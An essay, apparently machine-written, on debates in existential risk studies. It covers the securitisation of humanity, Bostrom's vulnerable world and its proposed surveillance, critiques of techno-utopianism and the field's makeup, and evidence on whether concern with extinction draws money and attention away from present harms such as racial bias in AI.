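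Wæver meant this partly as a warning. Other scholars wanted to count poverty, gender inequality and damage to the environment as security problems, and he thought they had not considered how the language of "us and them" would affect the politics of those subjects. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) lists the usual fears about treating climate change as a security issue: stronger executives, suspended rights, secrecy, state violence and a weaker rule of law. It adds that many government agencies already call climate change a security issue.

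### Sears's proposal

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, wanted to use the same logic for the benefit of the whole species. He was concerned with human-made dangers that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. National security protects the state, and human security protects individuals from threats such as hunger, disease and violence. Sears thought both were inadequate for these dangers and proposed a third framework, existential security, with humankind as its referent object.

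He warned that thinking in terms of national security could even make threats to humanity worse. A government that buys more warheads because its rival has done so may be acting sensibly for its own country, but if both sides keep doing this, a war between them could starve people on every continent.

Sears believed that the logic of security is the same whatever is being protected. Global Policy's tribute *Nathan Sears* describes his wider project as an attempt to rethink international relations and world order almost from the ground up.

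### Hobson and Corry's objections

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with stating openly what other writers on existential risk had taken for granted, but they doubt that security can move from the state to the species so easily.

Critics first object to treating humanity as a single subject, because this groups the people who produce extreme risks with those most exposed to them. It also gives power to whoever speaks for humanity. Højme worried about who the universal category leaves out, but even if it includes everyone on Earth, someone still has to say what humanity needs and what it may be asked to give up.

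Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as if they were threats. A threat is close, and one can trace how it would do its damage. A risk is a condition that might make some future harm possible. In February 2025 astronomers briefly estimated about a 3% chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid big enough to destroy a city, would hit the Earth in 2032. They knew where it was, and within days new observations had all but ruled out a collision. Nobody will ever be able to rule out in the same way that someone will one day design a terrible virus. If governments may use emergency measures against risks like this, the emergency never has to end. This seems to me their best objection, because most of the dangers the field worries about are risks in this sense.

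Hobson and Corry's last objection is about institutions. The practices of national security took shape around 1940, above all in the United States, and they depend on a sovereign who decides when the normal rules stop applying. Humanity has no sovereign, so either somebody creates one or the strongest states take on the role. Hobson and Corry fear the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", though they grant that existential security might instead produce collective measures that the world needs.

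### Two plans for nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence on which of these is more likely. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country and punish violations, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had the bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. It demanded that the United States disarm first, and the plan failed.

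This fits Hobson and Corry's suspicion quite well, since the plan for saving humanity also suited the country that proposed it. But the plan's failure was harmful too. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, and there were some 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War.

Weak states can also speak for humanity against strong ones, and can do so without overlooking particular peoples. In 2017, 122 states, most of them neither rich nor powerful, voted at the United Nations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its preamble warns of grave implications for human survival and recognises the disproportionate harm that nuclear activities have done to Indigenous peoples. However, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, so it does not bind them.

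Governments can sometimes protect everyone through ordinary diplomacy, without exceptional powers. They did so under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations ratified it, and richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply. The task was easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available.

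### Black balls and freedom tags

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers a danger that ordinary diplomacy might not be able to handle. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

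His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
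- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

To show what full protection might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. He compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it valued their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

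In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp object strongly to this, and in their 2024 revision they call it Bostrom's preferred solution. That overstates his position, because Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and says he has set aside most of the drawbacks of surveillance without finding them weak. He still lists several, including despots who become impossible to overthrow and a world government permanently taken over by a bad ideology. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA-making machines to anybody.

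He still says that protection against black balls is a considerable reason for worldwide surveillance and global government, and that the reason is stronger the more likely his hypothesis is. An ambitious government could quote this without the rest of his argument.

### Who would be watched

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,200 people worldwide. He expects that the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after the loss of a few great cities, which would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number that low would require a very accurate test. A system that wrongly picked out one person in a thousand would accuse 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for each plotter.

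These thousand people would probably not be a random sample. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face-recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The programs have improved since, but the people who decide what counts as suspicious would still bring their own assumptions.

Bostrom himself gives a further reason for caution when he writes that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Much of that damage came from states and the settlers and companies they backed, rather than from lone fanatics. He also notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the efficiency of modern government, and that better domestic surveillance could make such wars more likely.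 Peoples who suffered that conquest have more reason than most to fear a world government that nobody can resist, though they also have as much reason as anyone to fear an engineered plague.

Cremer and Kemp fear that measures taken against a risk could do more harm than the risk itself, and call this "response risk". They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. It allowed the indefinite detention of some migrants without criminal prosecution. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This correlation does not show that the provisions caused the deaths, since countries that rely on emergency powers may also be badly prepared in other ways.

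Cremer and Kemp's best example is nuclear policy. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to surround the weapons with great secrecy. They argue that this made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They add that powerful states, armed forces and technology companies are often the main creators of such dangers, and would also run the surveillance.

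### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp see what they call the techno-utopian approach behind these proposals. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being) and a strong form of longtermism (the view that effects on the very distant future can matter most).

Cremer and Kemp admit that few writers hold this whole combination of views in its pure form, but they see its influence in the field's best-known books. They think very few people in the world would accept all of it. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Neither survey shows what the wider public believes, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would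 accept some or all of transhumanism's premises. They are probably right that the combination is rare. They also concede that a rare view may be true, so they argue instead that it is dangerous to let one such view guide decisions for everyone.

Ord wants to postpone disagreement about values until humanity has reduced existential risk to a low level and can hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. The choices made before the reflection also favour some values over others, since a transhumanist sees slowing down technology as a risk while somebody else sees speeding it up as one.

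They accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a dangerous technology. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States tried as a weapon in Vietnam and which a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed. The accusation was fairer in 2021 than it is now. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and in a 2025 statement it called for a ban on superintelligence.

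To keep one group's values out of the science, Cremer and Kemp would divide the field into four areas of study:

| Area | What it studies |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Whether and why human extinction would be bad |
| Existential ethics | Which kinds of society are good or bad, now and in future |
| Catastrophic risk | What could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is |
| Extinction risk | What could make humans die out, and how likely it is |

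A utilitarian and a devout Catholic could then agree on the chance that a pandemic kills everyone, even if they disagreed about why it matters. The division would also prevent a common mistake in newspapers, which have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction, a much narrower event.

The separation can never be complete, as they admit, because researchers still have to decide which disasters deserve their time, and that decision depends on their values. The separation works well for extinction, where people can agree on what would count, but much less well for dystopias, because a society that one person considers dystopian may seem well ordered to another.

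### Who does the research

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, give the best figures on who works in the field. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They grouped documents that cited the same sources and removed groups on unrelated subjects, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient.

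| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Documents found | 3,437 |
| Documents selected for the review | 1,105 |
| Documents a year | About 10 in 2010, over 150 in 2023 |
| Publications from the United States and Britain | About 60% |
| Male authors | About 75% |
| Women among the ten most prolific authors | None |
| Publications on AI | About a quarter |

The United States and Britain have about 5% of the world's people. Most of the other authors also live in rich countries, many of them in Germany, Australia and Canada.

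These figures have limits. Jehn and colleagues searched for English phrases, so they would have missed a Chinese or Brazilian researcher who writes about the same dangers in another language. They guessed each author's gender from the first name. They also left out online forums, where much of the technical work on AI appears. Kemp, who co-wrote the review, had already criticised the field's lack of diversity, though the data and code are public.

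The absence of women from the top ten could be due to chance. If a quarter of authors are women and gender had no effect on how much people publish, ten authors picked at random would all be men about 6% of the time. The overall imbalance is measured across far more people and is hard to attribute to chance. Jehn and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from the field's origins in philosophy and the technical sciences, which are also mostly male.

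Cremer and Kemp say that analytic moral philosophers dominate the top of the field. Jehn and colleagues' results only partly support this, since many of the most prolific authors now work on practical matters such as how to feed people after a catastrophe. But the best-known works are still by Bostrom, Ord and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and people outside the field are more likely to have come across these works than a paper on emergency food.

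A field's membership, like an idea's origins, is a reason to look for bias but not proof of it. Membership can matter a good deal when researchers decide what to study. Ecological collapse, for instance, gets surprisingly little attention in this literature. A critic could attribute this to the interests of well-off men in Oxford and California, while Jehn and colleagues suggest that a large community of ecologists was already studying the subject under other names.

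The critics are not a representative sample of humanity either. Cremer was at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge when they wrote their paper. Hobson is also at Cambridge, and Corry is at Leeds. If where an author works were enough to discredit an argument, the critics' arguments would be discredited too. Recruiting people from more countries will change little if they all have to accept the same assumptions to get a job, so Cremer and Kemp ask for a wider range of beliefs as well as backgrounds.

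### What people elsewhere want

Jehn and colleagues report a study of the United Nations digital library, in which 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. In the research literature, AI is the largest subject, and nuclear war is too small a subject to form its own group. Since most members of the United Nations are not rich countries, this is a rough sign that the field's priorities differ from those of the world's governments. The sign is rough because the archives have covered nuclear weapons for much longer than newer hazards, and because diplomats do not always want what their citizens want.

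Public surveys include a wider range of people than the field does, but they seldom cover extinction specifically. Coleman and colleagues' studies, which included Chinese participants, are an exception. In 2017 the Global Challenges Foundation published a survey of more than 8,000 people in eight countries, including India, China, Brazil and South Africa. Some 84% considered climate change a global catastrophic risk. About 70% thought it might be time for a new global organisation with the power to enforce its decisions on such risks, and nearly 60% would let their country give up some sovereignty for it.

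That is more support for global authority than Hobson and Corry's argument would suggest. But the foundation campaigns for better global governance, and surveys in poorer countries often miss people who live far from cities. Agreeing in principle to a stronger world body is also a much smaller commitment than agreeing to wear a camera around one's neck.

### Would citizens do better?

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to have a say in which risks humanity takes. They suggest surveys, a more varied research field, and citizens' assemblies to discuss proposals before governments adopt them. They argue that the future of the species belongs to everyone, that varied groups make better judgements than a few similar experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept plans that might kill them.

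The second reason relies partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the result follows almost trivially from its assumptions and shows nothing about diversity among real people. The third reason has better support, since democracies have a good record of preventing famine. But the US president's power to launch nuclear weapons, which Cremer and Kemp rightly find alarming, arose in a democracy, and voters have tolerated it for about eighty years.

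Defenders of the field can reply that its main priorities do not depend on techno-utopian values. Shulman and Thornley base their case for preventing pandemics and nuclear war mostly on benefits to people alive today. Jehn and colleagues report Seth Baum's conclusion that all but a few measures against global catastrophe make sense on near-term grounds alone. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give us reason to avoid extinction. The reply is convincing about vaccines and food reserves, but it does not settle how much liberty to give up for safety, or whether a permanent end to technological progress would be a catastrophe. Those are the questions on which Cremer and Kemp most want other people to have a say.

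Another worry is that deliberation takes too long. A president who receives a warning of incoming missiles has minutes to respond, and no assembly could meet in that time. But citizens could decide years beforehand whether one person should have that power. In 2021 a global assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed the climate crisis online over about three months, which is slow for an emergency but much faster than treaties are usually negotiated.

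People who do not yet exist cannot take part in decisions, and a majority of the living might degrade the world at their expense. Experts have no mandate from future people either, so everyone who claims to speak for them faces this difficulty. One partial remedy is to ask living people to imagine themselves in the future, as the Japanese town of Yahaba did in 2015. Residents asked to plan as if they were living in 2060 were more willing than their neighbours to take on difficult projects early.

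Small peoples have a harder problem, because a fair lottery would rarely give any one of them a seat. With 100 seats, the chance that anyone from Tuvalu would get one is about 1 in 7,500. The world's 476 million Indigenous people could expect six seats, shared among some 5,000 peoples. Even an assembly that represented humanity perfectly could vote to flood a valley that is one people's entire homeland.

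The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, bars anyone from relocating Indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent. The declaration is not binding, but a right to refuse would protect a small people far better than a fraction of a seat. The right would have to be limited to a people's own land and institutions, because a state that could refuse all outside inspection of its laboratories would put every other people at risk.

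## Whether concern with extinction costs people who are harmed now

Many critics think that preventing extinction already takes money, researchers or political attention that might have gone to people who are harmed now, and that those who lose out are mostly poor, Black or Indigenous. A right to refuse does not help them, because it protects a people only from what others do in humanity's name.

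Whether anyone loses depends on what would have happened otherwise. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000. If a donor gives that sum to AI research instead of to one of these programmes, somebody probably dies who would have lived. But poor people lose nothing if the donor would otherwise have spent the money on a luxury such as a boat.

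### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Critics who think longtermism favours the rich in principle often quote one page of Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argued that what matters most is the general path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years, and that even ordinary good deeds might affect it. Curing a child's blindness, for example, improves the child's life, which he calls a proximate benefit. It also frees the parents' time, saves the school money and gives the economy a more productive worker, and these people affect others in turn. He calls these later consequences "ripple effects" and says they could add up to far more than the benefit to the child.

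On page 11 he applied the idea to saving lives. He reasoned that a life saved in a richer country may have larger ripple effects, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he wrote, saving a life is about equally important in rich and poor countries. But it now seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important", other things being equal.

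Torres has used the passage to argue against longtermism as a whole. Belfield reports in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) that Torres argued that longtermists would have to give to the rich rather than to people in extreme poverty, and that this reinforces "racial subordination" and white privilege.

The passage looks less like a policy when read with the rest of the thesis. Beckstead says he is discussing only how good the consequences of an action are, and he sets aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. One page before the passage, he also says that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or how good they are. That warning is fair, but it makes his confidence on the next page odd, because it implies that it is too early to say whose life has better effects.

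He himself, however, pledged as a graduate student to give half of his after-tax income, until he retired, to the most cost-effective organisations fighting poverty in the developing world, according to the EA Forum.

### When other things are equal

Defenders of the passage point to the words "other things being equal", because saving a life costs far more in some countries than in others. Suppose it costs $5,000 in Malawi and $1 million in the United States. A donor with $1 million could save 200 Malawians or one American. Average income in the United States is roughly 150 times Malawi's, so even if the ripple effects of saving a life rose in proportion to income, the donor should still choose Malawi. The margin is thin, though, and a slightly cheaper American programme would reverse the answer, which is the kind of result critics object to.

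Other things are sometimes equal, as when a doctor has two patients and one dose of a drug, which costs the same whoever gets it. By early 2021 rich countries had bought most of the available Covid-19 vaccine, and a rule that ranked patients by the ripple effects of treating them might have justified this.

Longtermists are not the only ones who face this problem. So does anyone who values saving a life by what that life will contain or produce. *Valuing lives instrumentally leads to uncomfortable conclusions*, a forum post that quotes the passage, also asks whether we should save an American before an Indian, at the same cost, if American lives are happier.

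Contractualists can more easily justify giving priority to people who are harmed now, because a patient who goes without treatment can object on their own behalf. Rethink Priorities, a research group, argues that contractualism generally favours helping very poor people who exist now over protecting future people, even when protecting future people has higher expected value.

The passage also fits badly with Beckstead's own scheme. He distinguishes changing the world's path from moving along it faster. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, he says, somebody else would have done so later, so the main benefit was getting it sooner. Innovation and productivity, his two reasons for favouring rich countries, look mostly like ways of moving faster. They may also be dangerous. People who study existential risk expect much of it to come from AI and engineered diseases, and rich countries do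 a large share of the research that could produce them. So it isn't clear, on the field's own assumptions, that extra innovation has good ripple effects.

Belfield does not discuss the passage, but he does reply to the charge that longtermists favour the rich. He says that longtermists may pay scientists in rich countries, but that they do so for the sake of future generations, just as a donor might pay for work on a malaria vaccine. He is right about who benefits, because we can't infer much about whom research will help from where it is done. But people who need help now still lose out, as Belfield accepts. He calls the choice a moral dilemma and says that most longtermists started out wanting to end extreme poverty or factory farming.

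He also reverses the accusation, arguing that the living exploit future people, who can't vote or speak for themselves, so a movement that speaks for them opposes the same kind of injustice as anti-racism does. This argument has some force, but moral equality doesn't settle who should get help first. Two hospital patients are moral equals, but the one who is bleeding is treated first. Many future people may also be much richer than anyone alive in Malawi today.

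### Where the money goes

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, states that worry about superintelligence diverts funding and policy attention from unemployment, bias and the power of a few companies, but he gives no figures. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that researchers in AI ethics see their rivals as better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some of those rivals deny having more resources.

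Effective altruism is the movement whose donors are most likely to choose between fighting malaria and preventing extinction. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated that these donors gave about $416 million in 2019. About 44% went to global health, 13% to farm animals, and 10% each to AI and biosecurity. That year, the donors whom critics accuse of abandoning the poor therefore gave more than twice as much to global health as to AI and biosecurity combined. The share for AI has probably risen since.

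The roughly $80 million for AI and biosecurity was also tiny beside official aid, which came to about $150 billion that year. Giving the full $80 million to poor countries instead would have increased their aid by about 0.05%. By contrast, in 2025 the United States dismantled its main aid agency for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

Even a small total could save many people if it were spent on malaria instead. At $5,000 a life, $80 million would save 16,000 people, each of whom would have had good reason to want it spent that way. People can also redirect their careers. Beckstead had pledged to help the poor, but he spent much of his working life on preventing catastrophes, first at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation where, according to the EA Forum, he oversaw much of the grantmaking on catastrophic risk.

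Some spending to prevent extinction also helps people who are harmed now. Covid-19 killed Black and Indigenous Americans at markedly higher rates than white Americans of the same age, so they stand to gain more than most from programmes that detect the next pandemic early. Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports such programmes without appealing to the far future. This case is harder to make for theoretical work on how to control a superintelligent machine, which helps nobody now and will help people later only if the danger is real and the theory works.

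Funding for work on AI's effects on society has also grown. In November 2023, some months after a burst of public warnings about extinction, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a coalition of foundations announced another $500 million over five years. These promises count against the idea that concern about extinction has taken all the money, but they can't show how much the foundations would have given if nobody had raised that concern. Only some of the money will go to people harmed by AI, since the foundations also want to support education and the arts.

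### The distraction argument

In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. In an answer that Silva and Oduro quote, he turned from those dangers to extinction, saying that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

Critics say that the same thing happens on a much larger scale. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this complaint from newspapers, blogs and an editorial in *Nature*, and set it out as an argument:

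1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about systems that do not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

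They find most of this unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives were already powerful, and industries that want to avoid regulation usually play down their dangers, as tobacco companies did. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

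Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still receiving funding. They accept that concern with extinction could distract somewhat from present harms. For example, a regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, while one worried about extinction might think this a waste of effort.

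The reply is stronger against the sweeping version of the complaint than against a modest one, because a law on deepfakes shows that present harms received some attention, but not that they received as much as they would have without the concern about extinction. The Californian example is also out of date, because the governor signed a law on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) in September 2025. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the examples but not to dismiss them. Still, the critics are making a causal claim, so they should provide evidence for it, and the articles that Swoboda and colleagues collected mostly don't.

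### Testing readers of the news

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested part of the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

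The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. If attention to extinction crowded out readers' other concerns, an experiment with thousands of people should have had a good chance of detecting it.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could have missed other kinds of crowding out. People can become more worried about one issue without worrying less about another, but newspapers have limited space on the front page and parliaments have limited time, so extinction could displace other issues there. When Coleman and colleagues made people rank extinction against other issues, it came well down the list, so forcing people to choose can produce very different results from letting them express concern about everything. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also saw only a few headlines, whereas an official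 might hear about extinction every week for years.

### Counting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro looked at researchers instead of readers. They collected the main papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. They kept the 69,290 papers with a usable abstract and sorted them in stages:

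1. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to ethics, safety, reliability or everything else. It kept 8,374 papers on ethics or safety.
2. A related model read those papers again and removed any in which ethics or safety was only a side issue. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.
3. The same model recorded each paper's methods, whether it mentioned harm to people, and how it dealt with race.

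They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Ethics covered harm to people and groups, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The percentages in the table are shares of all papers that year.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
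| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |
| Papers naming Black or African-diaspora communities | 7 (0.10%) | 24 (0.12%) |

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only because race is a category in their data. Another presents a method for studying image generators and applies it to bias, and the last uses Indigenous ideas to discuss the control of advanced AI. No safety paper names Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

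Safety researchers and researchers who document racial harm also use different evidence. Nearly 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, and only about 1% use data from human participants. Research on racial harm depends much more on participants, audits and systems already in use.

### How far to trust the labels

To check their labels, Silva and Oduro ran the same instructions on a model from another company. They report how often the two models agreed, along with kappa, a statistic that adjusts for agreement by chance. Kappa is 0 when the models agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

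| Label | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics or safety, as opposed to neither | 98% | 0.89 |
| Ethics or safety as a main concern | 85% | 0.46 |
| Mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |
| Focuses on race | 98% | 0.75 |
| Names Black communities | Nearly 100% | 0.91 |

One of the two researchers then settled 131 disagreements between the models by hand and sided with the original model in 96 of them, or 73%. That rate is not very reassuring, but these were the hard cases. When the models disagreed about whether a paper named Black communities, all four of the original model's mistakes were papers it had missed, so the true number of such papers is probably a little higher.

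The labels for race therefore look fairly reliable. The label for whether safety or ethics is a main concern of a paper is less reliable, and every total in the study depends on it. Nobody checked the papers on which both language models agreed, and both could have made the same mistake.

### Separate fields

The count of eight papers is partly a result of the definitions. The instructions were to label most work on social bias in language models as ethics, unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Sorting papers this way leaves little about race under safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and say they rely on measures that don't depend on the labels. But one of these measures is the number of safety papers that mention race, which plainly depends on which papers they label as safety.

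Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied many of the same conferences but counted work on robustness and explanation as safety. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of the pair's safety papers in their own collection, where Silva and Oduro's model had classified only 27% of them as safety and about 10%, or some 180 papers, as ethics.

Their better evidence is where papers appear and what words they use. The three ethics conferences publish 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 that focus on race. Only three of those 254 describe racial harm in the language of safety. Where a paper appears doesn't depend on anyone's definition, so race research does appear mostly at conferences where few safety researchers publish.

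This separation between safety and ethics research can hurt people. Developers use filters and extra training to stop language models from producing abuse. Several papers in the collection found that these measures harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented their findings as ethics, even though safety measures caused the harm, so an engineer who reads only safety papers might never learn that the filters treat ordinary African American English as abusive.

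Company policies are divided in a similar way. Silva and Oduro note that most leading developers' safety frameworks set limits for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but few include a plan for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A company may deal with discrimination elsewhere, but a rule that can delay a product has more force than a general promise to be fair.

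Moving race research into safety research might not solve this. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a case for absorbing that research on safety's existing terms, which could reduce people's experience of discrimination to another automated score.

The study covered only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a safety paper that reported tests of a system on different racial groups only in its main text. Abstracts show what researchers chose to highlight, which is informative about a field's priorities but is not a full account of its work.

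### Did safety take ethics' place?

The evidence that safety papers displaced ethics papers is much weaker. Ethics grew from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers while safety grew from almost nothing. The number of papers on race also grew slightly faster than the total, though the numbers are small. Safety gained most of its share from papers on neither subject, which fell from about 95% to 88% of the total. The conferences also accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so they could accept more safety papers without accepting fewer ethics papers.

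The figures most favourable to the critics come from the seven machine-learning and language conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 and safety reached 6.4%. If ethics had held 7% there, about the highest share it reached across all ten conferences, there would have been about 540 more ethics papers that year. There were 1,255 safety papers, so even on the generous assumption that a safety paper replaced every missing ethics paper, this could explain less than half of them.

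Very little of the safety research was about extinction, either. Interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, and training models to behave as intended made up 72% of the safety papers. Over six years, 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy systems. Some researchers choose interpretability because they fear extinction, and much of the work on catastrophe appears in company reports and online forums that the study left out. But much of the published safety research is about making today's chatbots harder to misuse. If safety research did draw people away from studying racism, the spread of chatbots and the jobs that came with them may have been a bigger cause than fear of extinction.

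### What would show displacement

A foundation's own records would be the best evidence of whether spending on catastrophic risk takes money from work on present harms. Many foundations rank proposals against a limited budget, so they know which ones narrowly missed funding. If audits of racial bias kept missing out in years when spending on catastrophic risk rose, and would otherwise have been funded, that would be strong evidence of displacement. Foundations seldom publish their rejections, but a willing one could let an outsider study them.

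Researchers could also follow careers. Conference proceedings list authors, so it would be fairly simple to take everyone who wrote about fairness in 2020 and see what they were writing about in 2025. Many moves into safety would support the critics, especially if they came after new grants appeared. The comparison would need to include people who left for other subjects, such as robotics or medicine, since researchers often change fields.

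In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. A public body is unlikely to show much more openly that one concern has displaced another. But the government emphasised crime and national security, and conservatives in several countries were attacking work on bias at the time, so it is hard to blame the decision on fear of extinction. A clearer test would be to compare what the institute spent on studying bias before and after the change, and find out whether another part of government took over the work.
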